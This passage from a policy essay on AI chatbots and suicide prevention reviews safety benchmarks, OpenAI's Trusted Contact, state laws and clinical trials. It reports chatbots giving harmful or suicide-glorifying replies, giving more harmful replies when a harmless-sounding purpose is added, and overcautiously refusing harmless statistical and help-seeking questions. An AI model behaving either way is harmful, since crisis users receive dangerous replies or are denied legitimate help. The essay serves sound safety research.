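These rules for teenagers screen users by age, so they leave out every vulnerable adult. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) had a language model play six people in suicidal crisis, from teenagers to an elderly widow, and counted the harmful behaviours in chatbots' replies. The worst average, 33 per conversation, came from a Character.AI persona talking to the widow at the stage when she was planning suicide. A ban on under-18s would not have protected a real person in her position.

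### The 30-question tests

A safer default protects users only if the model follows it consistently. McBain and colleagues (2025) tested this consistency with 30 questions about suicide in *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*. Psychiatrists and clinical psychologists first rated each question on a five-point scale, from very low to very high, for the risk that someone could use the answer to attempt suicide. The researchers then asked each of three chatbots every question 100 times and recorded whether it answered directly, meaning with specific information. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* lists the models as GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now well out of date.

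ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini never directly answered a very-high-risk question. At the next level down, ChatGPT directly answered 78% of high-risk questions, compared with 73% of low-risk ones, according to Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries*. Gemini was cautious about nearly everything. It directly answered only 25% of very-low-risk questions, such as requests for national statistics, while ChatGPT and Claude answered all of them (PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*).

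*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on seven newer models, again running each question 100 times. One of the seven was Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Four of the six authors, including Stamatis, work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and the company has helped fund a fifth author's research. Another language model judged the answers. The team ran all seven models without the extra safeguards that a finished app would add. The table shows the percentage of direct answers at each level of risk.

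| Model | Very high risk (6 questions) | High (5) | Medium (10) | Low (5) | Very low (4) | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 34 | 62 | 89 | 100 | 54 |
| GPT-5.1 | 14 | 79 | 69 | 93 | 100 | 68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2 | 56 | 66 | 92 | 100 | 60 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 55 | 36 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 | 13 | 65 | 53 | 22 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 | 2 | 19 | 69 | 63 | 27 |
| Ash | 0.2 | 0 | 18 | 27 | 5 | 11 |

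Six of the seven models almost never answered the most dangerous questions. The exception, GPT-5.1, gave direct answers 14% of the time, almost entirely because of a single question that it answered directly in 81 of 100 runs. Although GPT-5.1 was newer than GPT-5, it was more than twice as likely to give a direct answer at the high level. Unlike a pesticide ban, a chatbot's safer defaults can evidently weaken when the company releases a new version, and the change affects every user at once.

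The table measures how often each model answered directly and doesn't count the drawbacks of refusing, so it shouldn't be read as a safety ranking with Ash at the top. Some of the questions come from people looking for help, and a clinician would want those answered directly. When asked where someone with suicidal thoughts could find good resources online, the other six models answered directly in 74% to 100% of runs and Ash in 25%. Ash also answered only 5% of the harmless statistical questions. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that this could reflect indiscriminate avoidance as easily as sensitivity to risk, and that clinicians have yet to grade whether the answers were appropriate.

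The same paper repeated three other published tests, and the results depended heavily on the questions asked. The seven models were close to perfect on a set of plainly unsafe requests, and again when testers tried to persuade them over several messages. On ten prompts about self-harm and suicide written by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, the six general-purpose models gave potentially harmful replies between 8% and 44% of the time, and Ash 0.4%. When the tester added a harmless-sounding purpose, the rate rose for six of the seven models. Ash went from 0.4% to 10%, and the worst model reached 58%. Those six models do not yet meet the default described above, which is supposed to hold whatever purpose the user states.

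### Results on newer models

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 cover more recent systems and seem at first to disagree. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models in conversations of up to 20 turns with 200 simulated patients, whose problems included suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, about 99 out of 100, and Claude Fable 5 had the highest risk score, 96. The automated judge that scored the models agreed with the clinicians' consensus on 94% of items, more often than the clinicians agreed with one another (89%).

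Liao and colleagues were less reassured. Between May and July 2026, they collected 960 conversations of 20 turns each from the public versions of six products and counted nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as glorifying suicide or discouraging contact with other people. Claude Sonnet 5, the safest system they tested, produced at least one harmful behaviour in 47% of conversations and five or more in 10%. The figures for GPT-5.5 were 48% and 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced five or more in 36% of conversations, Replika in 77% and Grok 4.3 in 83%. The three Character.AI personas did so in 85% to 92.5% of conversations, and the highest rate came from a character presented as a therapist.

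GPT-5.5 ranked first overall on K-Bench but had a lapse in almost half of its conversations in the study by Liao and colleagues. These results are compatible because K-Bench averages a model's marks over many items, so one bad sentence in a long and otherwise good conversation barely lowers the score, whereas Liao and colleagues mark the whole conversation down for it. For someone in a crisis, that one sentence may matter most, which is a reason to take the stricter measure seriously. But Liao and colleagues used simulated users, modelled all of them on people in Singapore, and relied on a single language model, GPT-5.4, to judge the conversations.

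Results from both studies support safer defaults. In K-Bench, models averaged nearly 100 for clinical judgement but only 80 for exploring risk, which means asking questions that show how much danger a person is in. The lowest score for exploring risk was 22. Unlike screening, a good default mostly does not depend on this skill.

Liao and colleagues found that chatbots that recognised a crisis did not always respond well to it. Grok 4.3 fully recognised the risk in 85% of conversations but still had one of the worst records for harmful replies. Across the general-purpose chatbots, recognising risk correlated only weakly with avoiding harmful replies (0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect). If a model has not learned to reply safely, telling it that a user is vulnerable may not help much. An advocate of screening could answer that a flag has other uses, such as bringing in a human. GPT-5.5 also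 behaved better once the simulated user began to plan, with the share of conversations containing five or more harmful behaviours falling from 23% to 10%.

### Why safeguards weaken over long conversations

Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged that safeguards weaken over long conversations. Part of this effect would occur even if the model never got worse, because a longer conversation contains more replies that could fail. If a model gives an acceptable reply 99% of the time and its failures are independent, it has an 82% chance of getting through 20 replies without a failure and a 37% chance of getting through 100.

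Models also seem to get worse over long conversations. A chatbot bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, and after a few hundred messages that conversation may have settled into a tone or story that the next reply tends to continue. Vowels and colleagues describe several ways an acceptable exchange can gradually become unsafe. The model may never return to an ambiguous remark, repeat the same reassurance while the danger grows, or persist with advice that no longer fits the user's circumstances.

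A chatbot's replies can also become colder as a conversation goes on. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, asked 43 therapists and trainees to play fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model. Each client sent seven messages, each revealing a new risk factor, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt, in an order that varied between clients. The participants then checked each reply for five features of good practice. Over the seven messages, the model became less likely to invite the client to keep talking, which is the opposite of what clinicians recommend.

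Because every message added a risk factor, Judd and colleagues could not separate the effect of a longer conversation from that of a more alarming one. The result also concerns one fairly small model. Still, it shows that a developer who checks only for dangerous content could miss a chatbot that withdraws from the people who most need to keep talking.

Nobody knows how far the problem extends, because the tests are short. Liao and colleagues chose 20 turns after pilot runs in which most of their simulated conversations had stopped developing by about the fifteenth. Real users keep talking for longer, and the conversations at issue in *Raine* took place over several months. Good performance over 20 turns does not establish how a model would behave after that.

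The best argument for limiting sessions or memory for everyone is that starting afresh removes the accumulated text that seems to weaken the safeguards, and the developer does not need to work out which conversations have gone wrong. This argument is based on how the software works, since none of the studies above compared users with and without a session limit.

### Advice to put dangerous items out of reach

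A chatbot could also borrow a step from clinicians' safety plans. Whenever a user mentioned suicidal thoughts, it could suggest asking a relative to look after any firearms or medicines, without first assessing how serious the thoughts were. This is closer to the original meaning of means restriction than any other default, because it aims to get these items out of the person's home.

*Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 papers, found through searches up to December 2025, on how chatbots respond when someone discloses a risk of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots were generally good at empathy and validation, but none recommended limiting access to firearms, medicines or sharp objects unless the user raised the subject. Models released in 2026 may do better, but the newer tests are not designed to measure this. For example,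 the seven protective behaviours that Liao and colleagues score include no separate item for advice on limiting access.

One likely explanation is that the advice conflicts with the most widely accepted default, which is to avoid discussing methods. A model that has learned this default may also avoid telling somebody to lock a method away. A chatbot can in principle do both, since it only has to name a broad class of item and suggest who might look after it. There is also little reason to fear that raising the subject will prompt suicidal thoughts. Judd and colleagues cite clinical research in which asking patients about suicide did not cause such thoughts and may have reduced them.

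It is less clear that people would follow the advice. Free locked boxes made no difference in the Sri Lankan trial, and a chatbot's suggestion is a weaker intervention. Advice to move an item out of the home would at least avoid the problem of the household keeping the key. It would also cost almost nothing to give and would reach many people. If one in a hundred of the 1.2 million people a week in OpenAI's estimate acted on it, about 12,000 people would do so in one week.

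## The case for identifying vulnerable users

A safer default treats every user alike, but a few users need much more than it can provide. A chatbot that withholds method details and questions a hopeless remark may have responded well to someone in crisis, but that person still has no treatment and may still be alone that night. Supporters of screening focus on these people because their risk is far higher than other users'. Helping them usually takes a trained person's time, and nobody can offer that time without knowing who needs it.

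Rose also saw advantages in the high-risk strategy. He noted that it fits the help to the individual, who has an obvious reason to accept it, and that it directs limited resources to where they should do the most good. It also leaves alone people who were never in danger.

A chatbot company may be able to detect the week when somebody's suicide risk rises, which a clinic's records miss. If the 0.15% of weekly users in OpenAI's estimate have 200 times everyone else's risk that week, they will account for 23% of the week's suicides among users. If their risk is about 670 times as high, they will account for half. Nobody has published the real multiple, but it may well be high, since suicidal crises are often short and somebody who writes about a plan may be in one.

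Supporters also argue that a chatbot may be the only place where a person mentions suicide. *Asking About AI*, by Khazem and Rodulfo, cites national survey data in which roughly one in five American adolescents and young adults had used a chatbot for mental health advice, and most of those users had not told any clinician about it. The paper recommends that clinicians ask about chatbot use when they assess a patient's suicide risk. The survey doesn't show how many people disclose suicidal thoughts only to a chatbot, because people who don't mention their chatbot use may still tell someone about their suicidal thoughts. But it does suggest that many clinicians are unaware of their patients' conversations with chatbots.

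Crisis workers already have a model for responding to such a disclosure. The QPR (Question, Persuade, Refer) method trains ordinary people as "gatekeepers" who ask directly whether someone is thinking of self-harm, persuade that person to accept help, and refer them to somebody qualified. One person whom Saltz and Leibowicz consulted for their primer asked whether chatbots could do this job, rather than acting as emergency services themselves. Lines for Life, which runs a crisis line staffed by teenagers, campaigned for an Oregon law that requires companion chatbots to detect suicidal users and connect them to help, according to its *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens*. The Oregon Legislature's *SB 1546 B Staff Measure Summary* lists the chance to intervene during a crisis among the issues that legislators discussed.

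### What Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT

Sophie Rottenberg was 29 and had worked as a public health policy analyst. In the autumn of 2024 she was between jobs, anxious and sleeping badly, and she moved in with her parents. Her father, a psychologist who studies depression, helped her find a therapist, and both parents put her in touch with doctors. She died by suicide in early February 2025. Her parents and her best friend had not known how serious things were, and her therapist had not known that she was suicidal.

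Months later the friend asked to look at Rottenberg's laptop and found a conversation with ChatGPT that ran to nearly 1,800 pages. Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, shared the log with NPR, whose *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes it. Much of it is about everyday things such as recipes, cover letters and names for a puppy. But Rottenberg had also told ChatGPT to act as a therapist called Harry, and she told "Harry" that she was having suicidal thoughts.

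ChatGPT praised Reiley's daughter for her courage and gave her a six-step list. It recommended professional help and a safety plan and included the number for the 988 crisis line, but nobody knows whether she called. Reiley thinks her daughter found the advice easy to ignore because so much of it came as bullet points.

Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a non-profit for people with suicidal thoughts, read the log for NPR. She concluded that ChatGPT had responded to Rottenberg's requests and not necessarily to her state of mind. Whiteside would have begun by asking when the first suicidal thought had come that day and what had happened just before it. She would also have asked why Rottenberg did not want to tell her therapist, and helped her find a way to do it.

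The case supports screening in one important respect. Rottenberg described her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot whose owner could have acted on them, while the people who would have intervened did not know. The software detected them at least well enough to offer a helpline, but nothing more happened because OpenAI had no way at the time to involve another person. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be "connected to a human who's trained in suicide risk assessment".

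Reiley also believes that without the chatbot, her daughter would have let more slip to her friend, her therapist or her parents. If she is right, her daughter confided only in ChatGPT partly because it was available. A default that stopped it from posing as a therapist for anyone might then have helped as much as an alert. One case cannot settle that, and it cannot show that a phone call from a stranger would have changed what happened.

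### The forms screening can take

One approach is to have new users answer a few questions about mood, suicidal thoughts and past attempts before their first conversation. The software would score the answers and respond differently to people above a threshold, for example by recommending a human service or switching off certain features. The best-known clinical questionnaire of this kind is the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which runs from a wish to be dead, through active thoughts, to intent, a plan and behaviour. Its short version skips the questions on intent and planning for anyone who denies active thoughts, so most people finish it quickly.

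A questionnaire can ask about previous attempts and self-injury, which are the most reliable indicators of future risk according to Saltz and Leibowicz. They point out that most AI systems have no access to this history. But people who hide suicidal thoughts from a doctor have little reason to reveal them on a sign-up form, and someone who answers truthfully in March may be in a very different state by June. Saltz and Leibowicz list no entry questionnaire among the safeguards of the six large developers they compared.

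**Age prediction** sorts users by estimated age, on the reasoning that minors need more protection than adults. OpenAI began to introduce it in ChatGPT in January 2026. Its model estimates age from the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active and how they use the service over time. If the estimate is under 18 or uncertain, ChatGPT applies its settings for teenagers. Adults who are wrongly given these settings can prove their age, for instance with a selfie.

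Screening that doesn't rely on a self-reported date of birth is harder to evade, because a 14-year-old can easily type a false one. But age is a crude guide to suicide risk. Most teenagers are in no danger, and age screening would have classed Rottenberg as an ordinary adult.

A classifier estimates how likely each message in a conversation is to express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Claude's classifier, for example, triggers a crisis banner when it detects risk. Detection becomes screening only when the system combines evidence over time. Saltz and Leibowicz distinguish five scales on which a developer can look for risk: the single message, the whole conversation, several conversations, the account, and information from outside the service. Each larger scale comes closer to what a clinician would consider but requires the company to store more about a person's mental state.

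Classifiers can be designed to detect both explicit and indirect signs of risk. For the indirect signs, developers can draw on the interpersonal theory of suicide, which holds that a desire to die can arise when someone feels both that they are a burden and that they do not belong. Tom's remark that his sister would be better off without him closely matches the first of these feelings, even though it does not mention suicide. Software may not be able to reliably tell such a remark from ordinary gloom.

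**Human review.** Software can pass a flagged conversation to an employee or contractor, who reads it and decides whether the danger looks serious. A reviewer can recognise song lyrics or a scene from a novel that the software has misread. Review also makes stronger responses easier to defend, because a person has read the conversation before anyone outside the company hears about it. But it means that a stranger reads something the user may have told nobody else.

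The last step is to alert someone who can act. OpenAI introduced alerts for parents in September 2025, according to heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*. A parent whose account is linked to a teenager's can receive a message when OpenAI's systems detect signs that the teenager is in acute distress. A similar feature for adults followed in May 2026.

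### Trusted Contact

Trusted Contact, which OpenAI launched on 7 May 2026, combines detection, human review and an alert. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a user aged 18 or over (19 in South Korea) can nominate one adult, such as a friend, relative or carer. OpenAI's help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, adds that the feature is available in most countries but only on personal accounts, not in workspaces shared by employees or students. The user must supply the contact's email address and can add a phone number. OpenAI then sends the contact an invitation that gives the user's name and email address and explains the role. The feature becomes active only if the contact accepts within a week.

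After that, nothing happens unless OpenAI's automated monitoring detects a conversation suggesting that the user is in serious danger. At the launch, OpenAI described the trigger as talk of self-harm, but the help page mentions only suicide. Under the narrower wording, messages from someone who injures themselves without wanting to die might never lead to an alert.

When the monitoring flags a conversation, ChatGPT first warns the user that OpenAI may notify their contact. It encourages them to get in touch with that person themselves and suggests ways to begin. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the situation. According to OpenAI, a conversation does not go to human review unless the user has seen this warning. The company aims to finish each review in under an hour.

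If the reviewers agree the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app. The sample on the help page says that the user discussed suicide "in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern" and asks the contact to reach out. It contains no quotations or transcript. It also warns that the system may have misread the conversation and tells the contact that they are not responsible for keeping the user safe. OpenAI advises contacts to find a private moment, start calmly and directly, listen, and help the user find more support. Either the user or the contact can end the arrangement at any time.

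OpenAI is clear that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service. An hour is quick for a human review of a sensitive conversation, but some suicidal crises peak and pass in less time. The hour also covers only the review, and the contact may be asleep when the message arrives. Trusted Contact seems better suited to someone whose condition is getting worse over days or weeks, when a friend's call the next morning would still be in time.

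Warning the user before notifying their contact is honest, and it gives the user a chance to speak to the contact first, which may be the best outcome. It also gives someone who does not want to be found out time to stop typing. Wilcox told NPR that nothing prevents a person from using another account with no contact attached, and that a contact who declines the invitation could add to the user's distress. She called the feature a small step in the right direction.

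Few people may know that Trusted Contact exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), reporter Rhitu Chatterjee asked a colleague, Megan Lim, to create her first ChatGPT account. The sign-up process never mentioned the feature. When Lim asked about it in voice mode, ChatGPT replied that it could not see such a feature and that she might be thinking of another app. It corrected itself only after Chatterjee insisted. Chatterjee, her editor and several other users they asked had never received a notice about the feature. OpenAI told NPR that it did not yet work in voice mode, and that in typed conversations ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone in significant distress. The company described adoption as good but gave no numbers.

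Suggesting it during a crisis is late, because the contact has to accept an invitation before any alert can go out. Wilcox would prefer OpenAI to offer it to all users before an emergency. Whiteside and her colleagues held focus groups with members of their peer support groups, who have lived with suicidal thoughts or survived attempts. The members wanted to choose a contact in advance, while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, was less sure about people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. Many believe they are a burden, and naming a contact means asking someone to take on part of that burden.

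Rottenberg might have been one of them. She had parents and a close friend who would surely have accepted an invitation, but she had kept the worst from all of them. An opt-in alert works best for users who already want someone to know. The proposal Wilcox described to NPR would reach more users, because a trained person would join the conversation and ask what was going on, whether or not the user had named a contact.

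An offer to every new user would itself be a system-level default. Only the later decision about whose contact to alert requires estimating risk, so Wilcox's first suggestion is compatible with both strategies.

### What state laws require

Nearly a dozen American states now require operators of companion chatbots to detect users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer those users to crisis services. Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, found that none of these laws sets a threshold at which a chatbot must end a conversation.

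The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) was approved by the governor on 13 October 2025. An operator may not let a companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator has a protocol "for preventing the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The protocol must include a notice that refers the user to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

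The same act defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts customer service bots, most video game characters and simple voice assistants. Because the definition depends on what a system can do rather than how its maker advertises it, a general-purpose chatbot might qualify. The operator has extra duties toward a user it "knows" is a minor, including reminding the user at least every three hours to take a break. That wording does not require the operator to identify minors.

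The section on annual reports requires operators to use "evidence-based methods" for "measuring suicidal ideation". Oregon's Senate Bill 1546, which became law on 31 March 2026 according to BillSponsor's *Oregon Senate Bill 1546* (2026), requires such methods for detection itself. The text from the Oregon Legislature bars an operator from giving people in the state access to an AI companion unless its protocol uses "evidence-based methods for detecting input from the user" that expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or an intention to act on them. The protocol must also prevent the chatbot from encouraging suicide or self-harm.

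Neither California nor Oregon explains what counts as evidence-based, and Hanson knows of no highly accurate method that works at scale outside clinical settings. Oregon's addition of "intent" makes the task harder because a person can have an intention without stating it. A company that tries to infer intent may also create health data that other state laws restrict.

Other states word their requirements differently. Washington's governor signed House Bill 2225 on 24 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots*). It requires "reasonable methods" for identifying these expressions and lets the referral come from software or a person (Mayer Brown, 2026). Connecticut will require "clinical best practices and expertise" in the response, which Hanson considers no clearer. New York requires operators at least to detect such expressions and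 refer users in crisis to appropriate services, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts.

These laws require less screening than their supporters' language suggests. A company could apparently meet the duty to detect and refer with a classifier that triggers a helpline notice in response to a user's messages. The rules against harmful content protect all users by default. ChatGPT gave Rottenberg the number for 988, which is most of what the referral duties would have required.

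### What helps after someone is identified

Clinical trials offer some guidance on whether finding vulnerable people is enough. The ED-SAFE study, which Miller, Camargo and colleagues (2017) reported in *Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population*, enrolled 1,376 adults at eight American emergency departments. All had recently attempted suicide or thought about it. In the first of three consecutive phases, patients received the usual care. In the second, staff also screened every patient who came in for suicide risk. In the third, staff continued screening and added a second assessment by a doctor, a safety plan and other resources to take home, and up to seven phone calls over the following year. A relative or friend could also receive up to four calls.

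Over 52 weeks, 23% of patients in the first phase attempted suicide, compared with 22% in the screening phase and 18% in the phase with follow-up. Screening alone therefore made almost no difference, while screening plus follow-up prevented an attempt for roughly one patient in 20. The total number of attempts also fell (incidence rate ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.00). Miller and colleagues did not assign patients to the phases at random, so other changes at the hospitals could explain part of the improvement. The study was also too small to support firm conclusions about deaths.

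This result is a problem for laws that require only detecting vulnerable users and giving them a phone number. But patients in the usual-care phase were already in a hospital, where staff could refer them to treatment. Someone alone with a chatbot has less support, so a first referral might help them more than it helped those patients.

A larger comparison by Stanley, Brown and colleagues (2018) supports safety planning. Five emergency departments for American veterans gave suicidal patients a safety plan and at least two follow-up calls, while four others provided usual care. Among 1,640 patients, 3.0% of those given a plan and calls showed suicidal behaviour in the next six months, against 5.3% of those given usual care. The patients given a plan and calls also had about twice the odds of attending at least one outpatient mental health appointment. The hospitals were not randomised either,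 and the study cannot separate the effect of the written plan from that of the calls.

The most encouraging figures on deaths come from a randomised trial by Fleischmann, Bertolote and colleagues (2008) of 1,867 people who had attempted suicide in Brazil, India, Sri Lanka, Iran and China. Half received the usual treatment, and the other half also had an hour-long information session and nine calls or visits over 18 months. Two people in the contact group died by suicide (0.2%), compared with 18 in the comparison group (2.2%). With only 20 deaths in total, the true difference could easily be much smaller, and later trials of brief contact have had mixed results. Still, the intervention was modest, and very few trials of any kind have shown an effect on suicide itself.

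All three of these interventions relied on people. A trial by Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2022) tested interventions much closer to what a chatbot company could do cheaply, and the results were worse. The trial randomly assigned 18,882 outpatients in four American health systems, all of whom had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a routine questionnaire, to one of three groups. One group received usual care, another was offered care management conducted largely through online messages, and the third was offered a short online course, with a coach, in skills from dialectical behaviour therapy. Over 18 months, about 3.1% of the usual-care group harmed themselves, fatally or otherwise, compared with 3.3% of those offered care management and 3.9% of those offered the online course. The difference for care management could be due to chance, but the increase for the online course was statistically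 significant.

Nobody has established why the course did worse. Many patients took little or no part in it, and the full therapy involves far more contact with a therapist. But the trial combined a questionnaire, a risk threshold and an automated invitation, and the people who were invited did no better than those who were not. A company that plans to send flagged users to an online programme should first test it on some of them.

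A handoff to a person looks more promising. In a warm handoff, a provider puts the patient directly in touch with the next service instead of giving them a phone number. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. They also stress that advice to call 988 is not a safety plan.

Staffing is the obvious obstacle. Suppose a service made seven 15-minute calls, as in ED-SAFE, to each of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's weekly estimate. The calls would take 2.1 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,600 counsellors who each spent 25 hours a week on the phone. If a different 1.2 million people appeared every month, the service would need more than 19,000 counsellors, working in dozens of languages. A company could reduce that number by calling only the users its reviewers judged to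 be in most danger and showing everyone else a banner.

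## Whether a chatbot resembles a means of suicide

A safer default looks cheap compared with a service that would need thousands of counsellors. But the evidence that restrictions on everyone save lives comes mainly from household gas and pesticides, which, unlike a chatbot, can poison people. How much of that evidence applies depends on what a chatbot contributes to a suicide, which varies widely between cases.

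### Four roles

A chatbot can provide information about methods, help someone plan, encourage suicide (openly or by agreeing that things are hopeless), or become a confidant who takes the place of other people. The Raines' suit alleges several of these. A court may treat them all as one defective product, but a developer would have to restrict each role separately, and the comparison with gas fits some roles much better than others.

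Withholding method information comes closest to a pesticide ban, because both deny a person something that would make an attempt possible or more dangerous. But a person who has the information must still obtain the physical means, and information cannot be taken back. Britain's change of gas supply removed the poison even from the homes of people who knew about it, whereas a chatbot that stops describing a method makes no difference to users who have already read the description.

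Help with planning also fits the comparison to a means of suicide fairly well. A chatbot can answer follow-up questions and fit general information to one person's circumstances, which saves that person effort. Bans and barriers add effort, and the delay can matter because many suicidal crises are short. A chatbot that refuses to help with a plan leaves existing obstacles in place, though it adds no new ones.

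A chatbot that agrees with a user's hopelessness acts like a cruel or careless friend, which a means of suicide such as a pesticide cannot do. Stopping such encouragement is plainly worthwhile, but the fall in British gas suicides is a poor guide to how many deaths that would prevent. Research on newspaper coverage of suicide is a better guide.

The gas and pesticide studies are least useful for understanding a chatbot that serves as a confidant. Sophie Rottenberg talked to the chatbot "Harry" about recipes and cover letters as well as suicide. A developer who limits sessions, memory or a companion's personality takes away a relationship, or something the user experiences as one. The user might then go back to friends and family, or might have nobody to talk to.

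### Cognitive availability

Information can influence suicide by changing a method's cognitive availability, meaning how readily it comes to mind. Florentine and Crane (2010), in *Suicide prevention by limiting access to methods*, distinguished this from physical access to the method. Someone may have a dangerous item in the house for years and never connect it with suicide. *The leading methods of suicide in Taiwan, 2002-2008* takes a related idea from earlier work by Cantor and Baume, that a method also has to seem acceptable by the standards of a person's culture.

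If that is right, keeping people from thinking of a method could work somewhat like keeping it out of their homes. Florentine and Crane concluded that limiting either kind of access can be effective, provided that people in that setting are unlikely to substitute another method and that psychological and social help accompanies the restriction.

A later study, the large online survey *Patterns and motivations for method choices in suicidal thoughts and behaviour*, suggests that cognitive availability matters most while people are thinking about suicide and that physical access becomes especially important when they make an attempt. People often did not use the methods they had thought about. Withholding information may therefore act at an earlier and less decisive stage than a ban does.

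The other study, *Understanding the influence of suicide bereavement on the cognitive availability of suicide*, interviewed 20 British adults who had lost someone to suicide. Some had come to see suicide as an acceptable option, while the loss had put others off it. Everyone who discussed methods felt deterred from the one the dead person had used. Knowing more about a method evidently doesn't always bring people closer to using it, although bereavement involves much more than learning technical facts.

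### A new method in East Asia

The best evidence that information can spread a method comes from East Asia, where a form of suicide that had been almost unknown became common within a few years. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2014) found in national death records from 1995 to 2011 that its share of all suicides rose from 0.4% to 13.4% in Hong Kong and from 0.6% to 24.1% in Taiwan, with smaller increases in Japan, South Korea and Singapore. By 2011 the five places had recorded almost 50,000 more deaths in this category than expected from their earlier rates. The category includes some deaths by other methods, particularly in Japan from 2008 to 2010.

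Chang and colleagues found no evidence that the materials had rapidly become easier to obtain, but many more people had read about the method. Heavy press coverage preceded the increase in several of these places. The timing also fits the idea that the method spread through print. The increase began in Hong Kong in 1999 and in Taiwan, which uses the same written characters, in 2001. Japan and South Korea, which have different languages, followed in 2003 and 2008. Shared beliefs about death might also explain part of that pattern.

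*The Impact of Media Reporting* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2013) compared each day's newspaper coverage of suicide in Taiwan with the next day's deaths during the new method's early years there, from 1998 to 2002. Two leading newspapers published 334 articles about the new method in that period and 5,253 about suicides by other methods. Each article about the new method was associated with a 16% rise in deaths by that method the following day (95% confidence interval 7% to 26%). Articles about other methods had no such association.

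Deaths also lead to news coverage, so Chen and colleagues tested the reverse direction and found an even larger association. Each death by the new method was associated with 31% more reporting of it the next day. They gave some weight to the timing, since coverage peaked in February 2002 and deaths peaked in June. The period afterwards is more interesting for a chatbot developer, because coverage declined while deaths stayed high. Once enough people knew about the method, its use no longer seemed to depend on publicity. This suggests that withholding information works best before a method is widely known.

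Hong Kong's data do not show the same contrast between new and familiar methods. *Media effects on suicide methods* (Cheng, Chen and Yip, 2017) modelled 6,958 suicides and 6,308 news articles from 1998 to 2005, adjusting for unemployment, divorce and property prices. Each article about the new method preceded an estimated 0.56 additional deaths by it, and each article about other suicides preceded an estimated 0.50 additional deaths by other methods. These estimates are hard to believe because, multiplied by the number of articles, they would attribute nearly half of all suicides in Hong Kong during those years to newspaper coverage. Some of the clustering of deaths that the model attributed to the news probably had other causes.

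### When the method changes and the total does not

A new method could spread without causing more deaths if everyone who used it would otherwise have died another way. *Suicide epidemics* compared the new method's rise in Taiwan with an earlier rise in England and Wales, where a new source of gas came into use in the 1970s. The rates below are per 100,000 people aged 15 and over.

| Group | New method | All other methods | Total |
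|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 1999–2006 | 0.3 to 7.6 | 14.5 to 16.6 | 14.8 to 24.2 |
| England and Wales, 1975–1992 | 0.8 to 3.1 | 8.8 to 6.5 | 9.6 to 9.6 |
| Men in England and Wales | 1.8 to 5.5 | 10.7 to 9.8 | 12.4 to 15.2 |
| Women in England and Wales | 0.2 to 0.6 | 7.4 to 3.5 | 7.6 to 4.1 |

In England and Wales, suicides by the new method almost quadrupled while total suicides stayed level. The total stayed level largely because a fall in women's suicides happened to offset a rise in men's, not because people simply switched methods. Women's suicides by other methods fell by 3.9 per 100,000 while their suicides by the new method rose by only 0.4, so switching can account for at most about a tenth of that fall.

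Japanese men are a better example of substitution. Chang and colleagues found that as the new method spread among them, suicides by other methods fell and total suicides did not rise with it. In South Korea and Singapore, total suicides did not follow the new method's use either, although it was still too rare there to have made much difference. Among Japanese women and in Hong Kong, total suicides did rise as the new method spread.

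Taiwan's total rose by 64%, but this is less conclusive than it looks because the total had been rising since 1992 and did not rise faster after the new method appeared. Suicides by other methods had begun to level off in 1997, two years before the new method became common. This timing makes substitution a less likely explanation for the rise but does not rule it out.

The evidence that information affects which method people choose is therefore stronger than the evidence that it affects how many people die. Chatbot defaults that keep someone from thinking of a method would still be valuable if that method was deadlier than the alternative.

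### What reporting guidelines have achieved

Newspapers in most countries already have something like a system-level default, because guidelines ask journalists to leave out the method and location of a suicide, whoever may be reading.

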